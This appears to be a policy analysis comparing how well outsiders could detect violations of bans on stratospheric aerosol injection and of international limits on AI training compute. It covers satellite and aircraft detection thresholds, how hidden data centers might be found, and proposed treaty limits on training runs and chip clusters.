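A state that worries about someone secretly changing its climate needs to detect only releases large enough to affect it noticeably, which would take more than a few tonnes of SO2. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) wrote *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* to dispel this worry. They first surveyed possible experiments and deployments to establish how much material would produce a noticeable effect in an uninvolved state. They then examined two ways civilians in such a state could discover the program. Civilians could look for fresh SO2 plumes with the satellite instruments that already monitor pollution from individual sources, or they could spot the aircraft.

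Smith and colleagues conclude that either method would reveal a program long before it affected the climate of other states, but that small experiments with negligible effects at the surface "could easily be conducted covertly". This is compatible with the conclusion of Sellitto and colleagues that existing satellites cannot detect the first weak injections, because those injections are only tens of tonnes, far less than a program would need to change another country's climate.

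The argument that outsiders would spot the aircraft depends on how many flights a program would need. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) designed a gradual program with airliner-sized aircraft flying from bases in several countries. It would make about 4,000 flights in its first year and add 4,000 more each year, reaching 60,000 in year 15. They argue that such a program would be unlikely to stay secret.

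Their estimated costs average $2.25 billion a year at roughly $1,500 per ton, which pays for about 1.5 million tons a year. With an average of 32,000 flights a year, each flight would carry about 47 tons, so the first year's roughly 4,000 flights would release nearly 200,000 tons. If the material is SO2, that is about 0.1 Tg S, a tenth of the smaller program that Lange and colleagues simulated. Solar occultation might well miss a release of this size, but the operator would already be flying large aircraft into the stratosphere 11 times a day.

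A program to cool the Earth by 1°C by the middle of the century would be even more conspicuous. According to *Who could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection*, it would need a hundred or more specialized aircraft, which only ten states could provide. Ordinary airliners cannot carry heavy loads to 20 km, and a large fleet that could would have few other uses, so it would attract attention before it released anything.

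A program near the poles could do without special aircraft, because the stratosphere begins lower there. Duffey, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft*, find that existing large jets could carry out the injections. They warn that this could increase the number of actors able to deploy SAI and perhaps the risk that one would act alone. Using existing jets would also weaken the argument from aircraft sightings, because a converted airliner or tanker looks much like any other. But injecting at low altitude is much less efficient, so the operator would have to release more SO2 for the same global cooling, which would make the plumes larger.

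An operator could instead try to avoid the satellites that detect SO2 by releasing sulfuric acid or solid particles directly, but would still need the flights and create a measurable aerosol layer. To escape detection, an operator would have to defeat several independent methods at once, and no one has described a way to do that for a program large enough to cool the planet. Detection is least certain for a small or regional program that uses existing jets and an unusual material, a combination that the published tests do not cover.

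The table lists the smallest release for which there is evidence of detection with each method. Several of the real thresholds are probably lower.

| Method | Smallest release with evidence of detection | Delay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar occultation, sulfate layer | 1 Tg S per year, the smallest program tested | More than a month; about two years for the layer to reach full size | SAGE III is operating |
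| Solar occultation, alumina or calcite layer | 5 Tg of particles per year, the only rate tested | Unknown; the test covered only a layer at full size | SAGE III is operating |
| Satellites that map SO2 pollution | Less than it would take to affect other states' climates, according to Smith and colleagues | Shortly after injection | Operating |
| Infrared sounding by CAIRT | A few to some tens of tonnes of SO2, in simulation | Hours to a few days, according to Sellitto and colleagues | Not selected for flight |
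| Sampling by balloon or aircraft | No fixed amount; the instrument has to enter the plume | As long as it takes to launch a flight | In use for research |
| Sightings of aircraft | About 4,000 flights a year, the first year of Smith and Wagner's program | Within the first year, possibly before the first release | Possible now |

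## The smallest hidden data center that outsiders can detect

Outsiders can probably recognize an AI data center that uses more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide it. This estimate comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who assessed how well each method of finding undeclared chips works at different facility sizes. Someone searching for aerosols is looking for something unusual in a part of the atmosphere where little else happens, while someone searching for a hidden data center has to pick one building out of millions, many of which also have large cooling units, backup generators and high electricity bills. Most methods fail once a data center is small enough to look like a hospital or a supermarket.

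### Buildings and cooling equipment

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the building; a row of backup generators along the walls; and a nearby substation that connects the building to the grid. Free satellite images with 10 m pixels show land being cleared, but analysts need pixels of 30 cm or less to count the fans, and they usually have to buy those images.

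Cooling is the most useful of these clues because it also indicates how much power the building uses, as an Epoch AI researcher explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but the building can be as small as 2,000 m². That much cooling is unusual for a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, and some of those towers are modest rooftop units.

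A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents no longer looks unusual, because it can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found at hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units, the kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

The 10 MW threshold comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the method might also work somewhat below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis and that smaller facilities may be detectable with more effort.

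Searching a whole country for data centers is harder than recognizing one in a picture. Suppose inspectors ran software that recognizes data centers on images of a million buildings, and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand. They would have to rule out 1,000 ordinary buildings, perhaps to find a single hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known location but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. Even very large ones may look too generic to identify, and automated searching is still mostly an idea.

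The two assessments are compatible if 10 MW is the size above which analysts can identify a data center once they have a reason to look at the building. Epoch AI works in much this way. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana.

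Some large facilities lack the expected features. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the group could see the cooling equipment but mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and it calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

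Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from the side as well as from above. But the pictures still show only the outside of the building, so small data centers pose the same difficulty. A state can also close its airspace to drones and aircraft.

### Heat, vibration and network traffic

A data center releases a lot of heat in a small area. One that releases 10 MW from a 2,000 m² building emits 5,000 W/m², about five times the intensity of strong midday sunlight. This heat has been hard to detect from orbit because the resolution of thermal cameras there is too coarse. The Landsat 8 satellite records heat in pixels 100 m across, each covering five times the area of that building.

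HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 m. The Federation of American Scientists expects that the satellite could show heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves this to future research, so the method has no tested threshold for facility size. A facility in a 12-meter container would be three or four pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and many other objects of that size are warm. For now, thermal images are more useful for checking whether a known building is in use, which Epoch AI sometimes does with pictures from drones.

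Compressors and fans also cause vibrations and noise. Instruments can detect these only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard such measurements as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for unknown sites. They expect little from monitoring internet traffic, because a facility sends out only modest, irregular traffic during training.

### Power use and grid connections

An inspector with access to a utility's records could look for customers whose consumption is high and nearly constant day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have consumption patterns similar to those of data centers. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with an average capacity of 75 MW.

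Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, though this is probably an undercount. Inspectors could work through a list of that length, even with the smelters and mines added. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers exceed 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100s need, but millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much. Scher and Thiergart consider power records of little use for finding even a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes.

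These records belong to utilities in the suspected country, which may refuse to share them, but outsiders can see many substations. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, one of them 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists describes how an analyst could infer from satellite images that a third substation of about the same size would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's later announcement matched that estimate.

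This works less well in China and the Gulf states, where substations are often inside buildings, and for small sites. Colossus drew 8 MW from an existing substation, so a facility near the 10 MW threshold might not need a new one.

### Construction records and human sources

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each, and often includes the address, the owner and blueprints. Many local governments publish these documents online. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power capacity of each building, some from reports and some from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

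Documents and images are most useful as checks on each other. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. In Memphis, xAI received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35.

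The size of the smallest facility these records reveal depends on local law rather than physics. A strict permit system might cover a 1 MW facility, while a secret 100 MW government project would presumably leave no public documents.

The same is true of people who know about a site. One informed employee can reveal a facility of any size, but large projects involve more such people. Analysts from the research firm SemiAnalysis toured a data center campus in Inner Mongolia in September 2026. Nearly 30,000 construction workers were then working on 22 data center projects in the surrounding industrial zone, according to a local report cited in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026). That is an average of about 1,400 workers per project.

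If each person who knows about a secret site has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 63% with 1,000 such people and 5% with 50. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and point out that they have strong precedent. These methods would be less effective against a small team of carefully chosen people.

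### Detection by facility size

The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of facilities that nobody has tried to hide. The last column adds the time each facility would need to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues if its chips ran at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible cooling | Detection from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
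|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | Likely | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a small building | Mostly possible, mainly by satellite | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Much harder | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Infeasible from images or power use | Under 8 months |

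Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. For example, a building that looks ordinary in satellite images may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If satellite images and power records each missed 30% of facilities, and their misses were unrelated, only 9% of facilities would escape both.

The sizes in the table are approximate because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Based on the Meta engineers' figures, a 10 MW facility could run about 7,200 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the computing power of nearly 14,000 H100s.

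### The share of AI chips that researchers have located

Epoch AI has done the most extensive public search for AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had located facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, mostly without establishing which building they were in. (The 15% dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's database covered only 13 American sites.)

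That leaves 4.5 million chips. About 1.1 million are in China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because a million chips could fill a hundred facilities of 10,000 chips each.

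Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its database included 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is about three times the share it covered 13 months earlier. The group had expanded its database to other countries in that time, so the earlier figure largely reflected how far its search had progressed rather than how hard data centers are to detect.

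For the same reason, neither percentage indicates what an intelligence agency could find. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It learns of most sites from news, company announcements and other public sources, and many of the data centers missing from its database are well known locally. An agency could also use informants, intercepted communications and better satellites, and could examine every suspicious building in a region instead of starting from press reports.

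On the other hand, an agency enforcing a ban would be looking for people who don't want to be found, while most of the companies Epoch AI has looked for don't mind. Public information isn't enough to tell whether the agency's success rate would be higher or lower than Epoch AI's.

### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's analysis of the campus, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), shows what outsiders can learn about a foreign data center without the owner's help. Cottier and Bye started from satellite images of three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the northern zone had few or no cooling towers, so they were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings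 with dense cooling equipment.

To estimate how much computing equipment these buildings could support, Epoch AI uses a simple formula:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers estimated each unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans, which they compared with the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data center in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Estimates are usually less precise, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

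The result for the four buildings at Horinger was 286 MW. Images gave clues to which buildings were in use. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had colored ghost images, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page that tracks the site's construction, also mentions parked cars. Three buildings appeared to be operating by August 18, 2026. A local government notice in September indicated that construction of the fourth was complete, and Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

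A building can have all its cooling equipment installed without having full server racks, and satellite images can't show the racks. Epoch AI therefore applied the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which lowered its estimate of the power in use at the three operating buildings to 170 MW.

The images don't show the type of chip either. Cottier and Bye inferred it from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Since a 910C performs about as well as 0.76 H100s, the site has the computing power of roughly 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

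The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. That is precise enough to tell a major AI site from a minor one, or to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2, but not to check a declaration of exactly how many chips are there.

Horinger was also an easy site to measure. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and Huawei has published documents about the servers. Cottier and Bye knew where the site was and measured it using facts that its owner and the local authorities had disclosed. A hidden site of the same size would have similar cooling needs, but analysts would have to find it first and then guess more of the numbers.

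Horinger's chips are inefficient, which would make a similar site easier to find. Horinger's 170 MW supports 81,000 H100-equivalents, so a 10 MW facility with the same equipment would have fewer than 5,000 of them. At a given detection threshold in megawatts, outsiders could therefore detect a cluster with much less computing power if it used these chips instead of Nvidia's latest.

### Deliberate concealment

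These thresholds all apply to facilities that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that outsiders could not completely rule out a hidden facility of that size, let alone one of 10,000. They call the possibilities for concealment very uncertain. Scher and Thiergart are more definite about small sites, writing that a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000.

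In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide a data center under water and train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a faulty part in hours, but today's underwater units stay sealed until someone raises them.

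An underwater data center would be hard to detect once it was running. Outsiders would have a better chance during construction and maintenance, which require specialized shipyards and vessels that satellites can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that this is a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement. One of their reasons is that hiding a data center on land would be easier, which makes the conclusion less reassuring.

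Concealment raises the detection threshold above 10 MW and the secret capabilities of intelligence agencies lower it, both by unknown amounts. No public study has tested concealment against those capabilities.

### The detection margin for a limit on training

With 10 MW as a provisional threshold, it is possible to calculate a rough detection margin. Ten thousand H100s at half their peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four include a fixed limit on the size of a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the limit marks the smallest harmful run, the margins are

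10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^26) ≈ 0.006 for the strictest limit

10^27 ÷ (1.6 × 10^26) ≈ 6 for the loosest

Under the strictest limit, a facility just small enough to avoid detection could complete a prohibited training run every two or three days. Under the loosest limit, it would need more than six years for a single run. The second margin is similar to the margin of 4 to 8 for an SAI program that would cool the planet by 1°C, but it is less secure because seven facilities of that size working together could finish the run within a year.

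In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten write that a pause in AI development seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips needed to perform a given number of FLOP depends on how long the run may take. A violator with 1,000 chips can do the same training as one with 10,000 by running them ten times as long, if the result is still worth having by then.

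Technical progress also reduces the margin. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited estimates that chips' computing per watt was growing about 1.6-fold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. If both trends continued, a violator with new chips could do in a 2 MW facility next year what takes 10 MW today. A margin of 6 would fall below 1 in little more than a year unless detection also improved.

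## How much small-scale activity each ban could allow

Negotiators can set the limit of a ban where monitoring stops working, where harm begins, or at zero. Nuclear test bans took the first approach. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons each.

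The strictest proposals for SAI and AI training set limits far below what outsiders can detect from a distance. An SAI violation small enough to go unnoticed would barely affect the climate, so this gap matters little if the aim is to prevent cooling. Nobody knows whether an undetected violation of the AI limits would be harmless, and that becomes less likely as algorithms improve.

### Proposed limits on aerosol releases

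The proposed Non-Use Agreement would ban outdoor experiments of any size, since Biermann and colleagues give no minimum. They would not restrict ordinary atmospheric and climate research. They also suggest possible exceptions for local methods, such as making surfaces more reflective, but mention none for small releases into the stratosphere. Banning even small experiments fits their aim of keeping governments and funders from coming to see the technology as a normal option, because a physically harmless experiment could still make it seem more normal.

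Nobody can verify a limit of zero by measuring the air. Biermann and colleagues expect that a project's purpose would show in research proposals, funding requests or permit applications. Checking these documents works for open projects, such as an experiment a Harvard group planned over Sweden in 2021. The experiment needed public approval, and resistance from Indigenous people and environmentalists stopped it.

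The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity is more permissive. It exempts small-scale scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need them to gather specific data and have thoroughly assessed the possible environmental effects beforehand. The decision doesn't specify how many kilograms count as small-scale, or whether the open stratosphere can be a controlled setting. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts of a release and still disagree about whether it was exempt.

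In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Parson and Keith (2013) proposed a moratorium on any project that would change the global average forcing by more than about 0.01 W/m² over a year. Research below about 0.000001 W/m², a ten-thousandth of that, could go ahead if researchers announced their plans in a public registry, published their results in full and obeyed environmental rules that were the same everywhere, so that nobody could move an experiment to a country with laxer rules. Keith had a personal interest in the outcome because he was developing a stratospheric experiment of his own, which the article discloses.

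Both figures are averages over the whole Earth and a whole year, so they depend on the strength, area and duration of the forcing. A project would just reach the upper limit if it caused 1 W/m² over a hundredth of the Earth's surface for a year, or 12 W/m² over the same area for a month.

Parson explained in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) that the limit is 0.01 W/m² because this is about the smallest change that a decade of climate monitoring could reveal. The limit is therefore based on what people can detect in the climate's response, which is much harder to measure than the aerosol itself. A forcing of 0.01 W/m² is less than half a percent of the forcing from the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air.

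Parson and Keith proposed no rules for projects between the two figures. They thought such projects would add little scientific value and that hardly anyone would attempt them soon. *Geoengineering*, an Our World article published by the United Nations University, objects that they did not support their claim that only the very small and very large projects needed urgent action. The objection has some merit, because an operator preparing for deployment would have to carry out mid-sized projects first.

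In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent international body, proposed a moratorium on interventions large enough to risk significant harm across borders. No state has adopted it. Parson and Keith returned to the subject in *Solar Geoengineering* (2024), where they suggest extending the moratorium to some smaller interventions that could open a path to global deployment and disrupt relations between states before they changed the climate much. They still oppose banning small experiments, and note that some of the proposed experiments that met the strongest opposition were millions to billions of times too small to have a discernible effect on the climate.

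### The 0.01 W/m² limit in tonnes of sulfur

To compare Parson and Keith's upper limit with a detection threshold, it helps to convert it into sulfur. Lange and colleagues put the forcing from 1 Tg S per year at about 0.3 W/m². If forcing is proportional to the amount injected, the limit corresponds to

0.01 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.033 Tg S per year

or about 33,000 tonnes of sulfur, which is 67,000 tonnes of SO2. The smallest program that anyone has shown to be detectable by solar occultation is 1 Tg S per year. With the legal limit in place of the smallest harmful activity, the detection margin is

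33,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.03

An operator could therefore exceed the limit 30-fold before reaching a size at which detection has been demonstrated. The true detection threshold in quiet years may be nearer 0.1 to 0.3 Tg S, which would raise the margin to between 0.1 and 0.3, still below 1.

The figure of 33,000 tonnes is rough because each additional tonne cools less than the one before. Lange and colleagues cite a forcing of 1.79 to 2.06 W/m² for 10 Tg S per year, or about 0.2 W/m² per Tg, a third less than at 1 Tg, so a program much smaller than 1 Tg should cool more per tonne. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 W/m² per Tg for programs with a forcing below 0.5 W/m². At that rate, 12,500 to 17,000 tonnes of sulfur a year would reach the limit.

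Estimates of forcing also differ between models, even for programs of the same size. Forcing depends on the height and latitude of the injections, which affect how long the droplets stay up. It also depends on the age of the program, because the same injections cause less forcing while the layer is still growing than they will later.

The margin stays below 1 across the whole range from 12,500 to 33,000 tonnes, but the choice of model would matter in a dispute. If a state released 25,000 tonnes in a year, some models would show that it had broken the limit and others would not, so each side could choose one that supported its case. Negotiators could avoid this argument by writing the limit in tonnes of sulfur, but they would then need separate limits for alumina, calcite and any other particle.

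### What could go undetected under such a limit

A margin of 0.03 is less worrying than it looks, because it compares detection with a legal limit far below the amount that would seriously affect the climate. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take 4 to 8 Tg S per year, which is 120 to 240 times the limit of 33,000 tonnes. If cooling is proportional to the amount injected, a program right at the limit would cool the planet by less than 0.01°C.

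A program's flights could also reveal it, even without solar occultation. Smith and Wagner's aircraft would carry about 47 tons each, so releasing 67,000 tonnes of SO2 would take roughly 1,400 flights a year, or four a day. Existing satellites might miss the individual plumes, since Sellitto and colleagues find that these satellites cannot observe releases of up to some tens of tonnes. But four flights into the stratosphere by large aircraft every day would be hard to keep secret, especially if the aircraft needed special designs.

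An actual deployment might also start close to this limit. *Counter-Geoengineering* describes a "temporary, moderate, and responsive" scenario by Keith and MacMartin, in which an operator injects 35,000 tonnes of sulfur in the first year and raises the annual rate by 35,000 tonnes each year after that. The first year's injection would just reach the limit by the lower estimate of forcing and would be nearly three times the limit by the higher one. Injections would then have to grow 3- to 9-fold to reach the 0.1 to 0.3 Tg that solar occultation can perhaps detect. The undetected violation would then be the start of a real program rather than a stray experiment, though it would still have done little to the climate.

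Governments could instead raise the limit to one that solar occultation can verify. A limit of 1 Tg S per year would have a margin of about 1 on present evidence, but it would allow perhaps 0.1 to 0.25°C of cooling. States that want a ban would probably find that hard to accept. They would do better to keep a low legal limit and acknowledge that satellites can verify only a higher one. A low limit would still give honest governments a rule to follow and make an informant's report or a leaked document legally relevant.

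### Balloon releases

A violation can be far below the limits, as Make Sunsets' balloons show. Legal Planet reports that the company sells "cooling credits" at $5 per gram. A balloon carrying 2 kg of SO2 contains 1 kg of sulfur, so reaching 0.01 W/m² would take 33 million such balloons a year, about one every second. Even Parson and Keith's lower figure, for permitted research, corresponds to about 3,300 balloons a year, or 1,250 if the forcing per tonne of sulfur matches the highest estimate.

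The company's releases would be small enough to fall in the range that Parson and Keith consider harmless. They would still conflict with the aims of the Non-Use Agreement, and with Tennessee's law if the company launched from there. The exemption in the 2010 decision would hardly apply, because selling credits is not a scientific study.

No satellite can detect these balloons, but the releases are publicly known because the company advertises them and reports its launches under an American law on weather modification. Its work in Mexico without permission also became public. A competitor that kept quiet could release the same amount for years without anyone noticing and without changing the climate.

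Rules written for scientists can miss small commercial releases. Parson and Keith describe how a Haida village paid in 2012 to have 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust spread over 10,000 km² of ocean off British Columbia, hoping to restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. The money came from outside science, so the project bypassed peer review. Canadian authorities apparently didn't know about it, and it broke no international law. Parson and Keith conclude that scientists cannot govern such activity alone and that governments have to back the rules.

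### The draft limits on AI training

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits the size of training runs and unregistered chip clusters. The table shows the main limits.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
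| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Cluster of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer | Allowed without monitoring |

The upper limit is slightly below the compute used to train leading models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so an agreement could not stop people from running them. The separate limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models, which an agreement could still do.

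Parson and Keith set no rules for the range between their two figures, whereas Scher and colleagues propose detailed rules for the equivalent range. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. During training, the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause. The coalition would also learn from these runs how capable models of a given size were becoming, so that it could adjust the limits.

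The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. In this respect the draft is more flexible than the Non-Use Agreement.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Sixteen chips compared with ten thousand

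An outsider can't observe a training run's total FLOP, which is one reason the draft also limits clusters. The number of chips determines how fast a developer can train. At 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for a real training run, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Sixteen H100 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume the chips run at 50% of peak speed and use a less precise number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast. On either estimate, few people would choose to break the rule this way. The same 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in one to three weeks.

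With 10,000 H100s, about the smallest number that satellites reliably reveal, the calculation gives 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. These chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. The detection margin for the cluster limit is therefore

16 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0016

which is about a twentieth of the margin for the 0.01 W/m² limit on SAI.

A cluster of 17 chips is arguably no danger, so the margin could instead be based on the smallest cluster that could finish a banned run in a reasonable time. About 80 H100s could do so in a year, which raises the margin to 0.008. Remote sensing alone still could not verify this limit, because 80 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

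For clusters too small to recognize from above, Scher and colleagues rely on domestic authorities, sales records, interviews and inspections. They also consider introducing the rules in stages, starting with data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Staging would give inspectors time to prepare, but it would also give a cheating state more time to hide its chips.

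Spreading training over many small sites weakens any limit on cluster size, so in 2026 the drafters added a memory limit of 1,280 GB per cluster, the total memory of 16 H100s (MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026)).

Other proposals set limits closer to what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in three of them: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button". The first two also limit a cluster's computing speed. The table gives this limit as the number of H100s that would reach it at peak speed. The last column is calculated with chips running at 40% of peak speed.

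| Proposal | Training banned above | License or monitoring from | Cluster limits in H100-equivalents | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored above 16 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 4 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 100, ban above 10,000 | 8 years |
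| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | License above 1,000, ban above 100,000 | 8 years |

Satellites could help a lot with the last two proposals' bans on very large clusters, at least where nobody was hiding the clusters. They would help much less with the licensing rules, which start at 100 or 1,000 chips. So even the looser proposals depend partly on finding facilities that look ordinary from above.

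### Whether 16 chips is too strict

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need roughly 2,500 years for a run of that size, and no run that large had yet caused a catastrophe. A critic could therefore argue for a looser rule, under which unmonitored chips would need 50 years to match such a model even if better algorithms cut the compute required tenfold. That rule would allow about 64 H100s running at half their peak speed, four times the number in the draft.

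Part of the disagreement is about what the rule should prevent. The critic wants to keep unmonitored clusters from matching the largest models of 2025, which were trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times less. They chose such a low figure mainly because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. They cite a 2024 study that estimates it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a developer could match the largest 2025 models with only 10^24 FLOP.

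To keep the same abilities out of reach, the coalition would have to shrink the cluster limit just as quickly. The limit would fall from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

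The amount of computing needed also falls unevenly. The same study estimated that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another such invention could make a safe limit unsafe with little warning. The head of the technical body could respond by immediately lowering the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower.

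This reply is convincing if research continues at its usual pace. But the draft would also restrict research on better algorithms to slow this trend. If those restrictions worked well, 64 chips might be safe for a long time, and the stricter limit would mainly be a safeguard in case the restrictions failed. Whether that safeguard is worthwhile depends on how much it would burden chip owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals, but it would affect a university department or small company with three standard eight-chip servers in one building. Such owners might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this a modest burden because many people already rent computing this way.

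Raising the limit from 16 chips to 64 would make verification only slightly easier. Clusters of either size are far too small for satellites to detect, so inspectors would have to find them through records and informants.

### The enforcement breaking point

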